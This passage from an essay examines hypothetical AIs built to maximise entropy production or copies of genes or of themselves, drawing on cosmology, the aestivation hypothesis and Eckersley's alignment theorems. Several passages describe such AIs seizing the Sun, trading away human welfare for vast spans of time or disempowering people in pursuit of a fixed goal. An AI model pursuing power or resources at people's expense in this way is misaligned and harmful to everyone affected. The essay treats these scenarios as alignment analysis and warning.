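An AI that maximised the total could wait for the universe to cool. The radiation that fills space is now at about 2.7 K, and it is getting colder as the universe expands. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that this cooling may be why we see no aliens, because advanced civilisations may be aestivating, which means sleeping through a hot season.

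Their argument is about computation. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, so a joule can erase more bits when T is lower. In about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature of space will reach a floor of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, and a joule will then be able to erase roughly 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. A joule of heat will also produce more entropy then, by the same factor. Without the floor, the AI could always do better by waiting another year, so it would never release any energy.

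Even then, the AI would have to use its energy slowly, because its waste heat would warm it. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies would stay at about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ K, far above the floor, even if it used only one watt. The total achievable with a fixed store of energy grows as the fourth root of the time taken, so spending the energy 10,000 times as slowly yields ten times as much.

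Over 1.4 trillion years, a discount rate of five billionths of one per cent a year is enough to cancel a gain of 10³⁰. An AI that discounted the future at 3% a year, as a government might when planning a bridge, would burn everything now. Sandberg and colleagues expect advanced civilisations to discount very little, partly because they could switch themselves off and experience the wait as an instant. That may be true of a civilisation, but an AI would use whatever rate its designers had given it.

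Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the aliens have no reason to sleep yet. A civilisation can put its entropy into matter that it controls and that isn't yet in equilibrium, such as two tanks of water at different temperatures, instead of sending waste heat into the sky. Waiting helps only after the civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to equilibrium.

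For an AI that maximised total entropy, this means that burning fuel today costs nothing as long as the heat doesn't escape. Suppose it has a block of matter at 300 K with heat capacity C, and the sky will cool from 3 K to 0.03 K. When the block cools to the temperature of the sky, T, the entropy created is

C(300/T − 1 − ln(300/T))

If the AI lets the block cool to 3 K straight away, it creates about 94C of entropy. Letting the block then cool along with the sky adds almost nothing, because heat flowing across a tiny temperature difference creates hardly any entropy. If the AI instead seals the block until the sky reaches 0.03 K, it creates about 9,990C, over a hundred times as much.

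Bennett and colleagues add that the cooling sky gives a civilisation an extra reason to seize as much of the universe as possible, including matter already in equilibrium. They doubt that their simple model captures everything about the far future, such as how well anything could insulate heat for so long. But if the model is roughly right, an AI that maximised the total would want to stop the Sun from shining into a warm sky. It would shut the Sun away and leave the Earth in the dark, whereas the other AI would paint the Earth black to catch more sunlight.

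Sandberg and colleagues point out that a star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime, so a civilisation that could turn the rest into energy would lose little by letting stars burn. The loss would still matter to a strict maximiser, because 0.07% of the Sun's mass is more than 200 times the mass of the Earth.

### Black holes and the edge of the universe

Either AI might go beyond producing heat and merge black holes. A black hole of mass M has an entropy of 4πkGM²/(ħc), where k, G, ħ and c are physical constants. Because the mass is squared, merging two equal black holes doubles their total entropy if no mass escapes.

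Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, estimate that the supermassive black holes at the centres of galaxies contain 3.1 × 10¹⁰⁴ k of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. All the photons in the observable universe contain 5.4 × 10⁸⁹ k, and all the stars 9.5 × 10⁸⁰ k. Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, give a much lower estimate for the supermassive black holes, about 8.6 × 10¹⁰¹ k, which is still more than a trillion times the figure for photons.

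The formulas make it possible to compare what an AI could do with the mass of one Sun, or with a billion Suns in one place. The rows for heat assume that the AI can turn all the mass into energy.

| Use of the matter | One Sun (k) | A billion Suns (k) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it as stars | 2 × 10⁵⁸ | 2 × 10⁶⁷ |
| Release it as heat at 2.7 K | 5 × 10⁶⁹ | 5 × 10⁷⁸ |
| Make one black hole | 1 × 10⁷⁷ | 1 × 10⁹⁵ |
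| Release it as heat at 10⁻⁸ K | 1 × 10⁷⁸ | 1 × 10⁸⁷ |
| Release it as heat at 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 5 × 10⁹⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁰⁸ |

If the AI has to act now, making black holes is by far the best way to produce entropy. If it can wait, the best choice depends on how cold it can get. Sandberg and colleagues think that a realistic civilisation would run at about 10⁻⁸ K, and at that temperature a black hole is better than releasing heat for any mass above about a dozen Suns. At the theoretical minimum temperature, releasing heat is always better. Black holes also eventually evaporate into radiation with even more entropy.

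The universe falls well short of maximising entropy production. According to *How greedy is the Universe?* (2026), the growth of black holes produces at least 10¹⁶ times as much entropy as any process involving radiation. But most matter has never gone into a black hole, and the universe's total rate of entropy production has fallen since it peaked roughly 8 to 10 billion years ago.

The choice of region is a problem at this scale too. Egan and Lineweaver add up the entropy in two ways. The first follows a fixed collection of matter as the universe expands. The second counts everything inside the cosmic event horizon, the distance beyond which light sent out now will never reach us, plus the entropy of the horizon itself. The horizon's entropy is about 2.6 × 10¹²² k, some 10¹⁹ times that of all the black holes inside it. As galaxies drift out past the horizon, the entropy of their black holes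 drops out of the second total, but an increase in the horizon's own entropy makes up for the loss.

An AI that used the first method would build black holes, while one that used the second would care mainly about the horizon, where a tiny percentage change outweighs all the black holes combined. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) finds the same contrast for civilisations that spread through space turning matter into radiation. Their effect on total entropy is negligible beside that of black holes if you leave out the horizon, but larger than that of all the black holes if you include it. The horizon may not last, since its finite size depends on dark energy staying constant, as Profumo and colleagues note. Whether dark energy will stay constant is an open question in cosmology, and the second AI's goal would depend on the answer.

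If the AI counts all of future time, whether its choice of policy matters depends on how the universe's entropy behaves in the long run. Pavón and Radicella (2012) suggest in *Does the entropy of the Universe tend to a maximum?* that it will approach a finite maximum. If that maximum is the same whatever the AI does, every policy has the same total, and the AI has no reason to prefer any of them. The physicist Steven Frautschi, quoted in *Entropy and Eschatology*, calculated in 1982 that entropy would level off while falling further below its maximum possible value. In that case, the AI would have something to gain by acting.

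### Copies of what?

The designers of an AI that maximised fitness would have to make just as many decisions, starting with whose genes it should spread. If they chose human DNA and counted copies, the AI could fill tanks with human cells and dispense with people. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. A tumour killed an American woman called Henrietta Lacks in 1951, but it would score highly on a count of DNA copies because laboratories around the world still grow cells descended from it.

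Counting children would rule out the tanks of cells, but the AI could still raise as many children as possible in misery. If the designers instead told the AI to copy itself, they would have to say how much a copy may differ from the original. Requiring exact copies would prevent the AI from ever improving its own code, while allowing large differences might make almost any program count as a copy.

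An AI that cared only about copying itself would be a "pure replicator", a term from Gómez-Emilsson's *The Universal Plot* (2017). Such an agent uses all its resources to survive and reproduce, and it doesn't care how its own experiences or anyone else's feel. Gómez-Emilsson presumes genes are pure replicators but thinks people aren't, because natural selection happened to produce minds that value love and creativity as well as survival. A pure replicator would keep pain if it helped to avoid damage, and would drop music unless it led to more copies.

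Gómez-Emilsson says a pure replicator's main advantage is that it uses no resources to make the world better. Judging by Shulman's estimate for the Locusts and the Eudaimonians, that advantage may be small. Gómez-Emilsson also saw reasons for hope in 2017, such as the large share of the economy devoted to pleasant experiences. If people didn't build a pure replicator, they wouldn't have to compete with one.

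Boredom would also be missing, as Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) explains. People get bored, so they keep looking for new stories and games even when the old ones are good. An AI with a simple goal would explore only while the information was useful. Once it had found the best design for a factory that makes copies, it would build that factory again and again. Yudkowsky thinks a future that repeated one thing forever would have lost most of its value, even if the thing was pleasant.

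### One term among several

Engineers could instead make a natural quantity one part of a larger goal, most simply through a weighted sum. Suppose an AI values human welfare and entropy, weighted so that the entropy the Earth produces in a year counts 1% as much as a year of everyone's welfare. Crushing one star with the mass of the Sun into a black hole would create about 10³² times as much entropy as the Earth produces in a year. Even with entropy weighted so lightly, the AI would give up everyone's welfare for 10³⁰ years to do this.

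*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) describes the same problem with weighting total against average well-being. A weight that seems sensible for today's population can become unsuitable once technology allows a much larger population. The engineers could cap the entropy term at today's level, but the term would then give the AI little reason to do anything new.

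A natural quantity works better as a limit than as a goal. An upper limit on entropy production would stop an AI from building heavy industry across a continent, and you could check compliance by measuring heat. It wouldn't stop all harm, since sending a fraudulent email takes very little energy. Engineers could also set a minimum for the number of options people have, or a maximum for a robot's prediction error. In each case, the AI's main goal would still have to come from somewhere else.

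Eckersley has a deeper objection, which applies to any AI that makes important decisions about human lives. He thinks such a system should not have a strict objective function, meaning one that ranks every outcome against every other. One of his examples, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, involves four possible populations:

1. A small population has excellent lives.
2. The same people are slightly happier, and there is also a huge number of others whose lives are barely worth living. This seems no worse than the first population, since it only adds good things.
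3. The population is as large as the second, but everyone is equally well off, with a life slightly better than the worst ones there. This seems at least as good as the second population, because it is fairer.
4. Everyone in the third population is a little happier, though their lives are still barely worth living. This is clearly better than the third.

The fourth population should therefore be better than the first. But many people think that a population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living. No ranking can satisfy all four judgements.

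Ranking these populations by entropy production avoids the contradiction, but only because the ranking leaves out how well anyone's life goes. A resting person gives off about 100 watts of heat, so the three large populations produce far more entropy than the small one and about the same as one another.

Eckersley recommends building the uncertainty into the AI instead. The AI could leave some comparisons undecided. In a cycle like this it has to leave at least two undecided, because if there were only one, the other three would settle it. Alternatively, it could give each comparison a probability. Any consistent ranking must contradict at least one of the four judgements, so their probabilities of error add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 25% or more. For a cycle of n judgements, the 25% becomes 1/n. When the AI is unsure, it could ask a person or do nothing, though Eckersley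 admits that none of the responses is ideal.

He also offers two conjectures. The first is that a powerful agent will nearly always try to disempower others if it is certain of its goal and can always pursue that goal further. An AI that maximised entropy production would fit this description closely. The second is that a powerful agent that is uncertain of its goals won't try to disempower others unless they probably threaten a wide range of goals.

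The exception in the second conjecture may be large, because people use energy and matter that would be useful for nearly any goal. For example, an AI that wasn't sure whether to maximise entropy or copies of itself would still have a reason to take control of the Sun.
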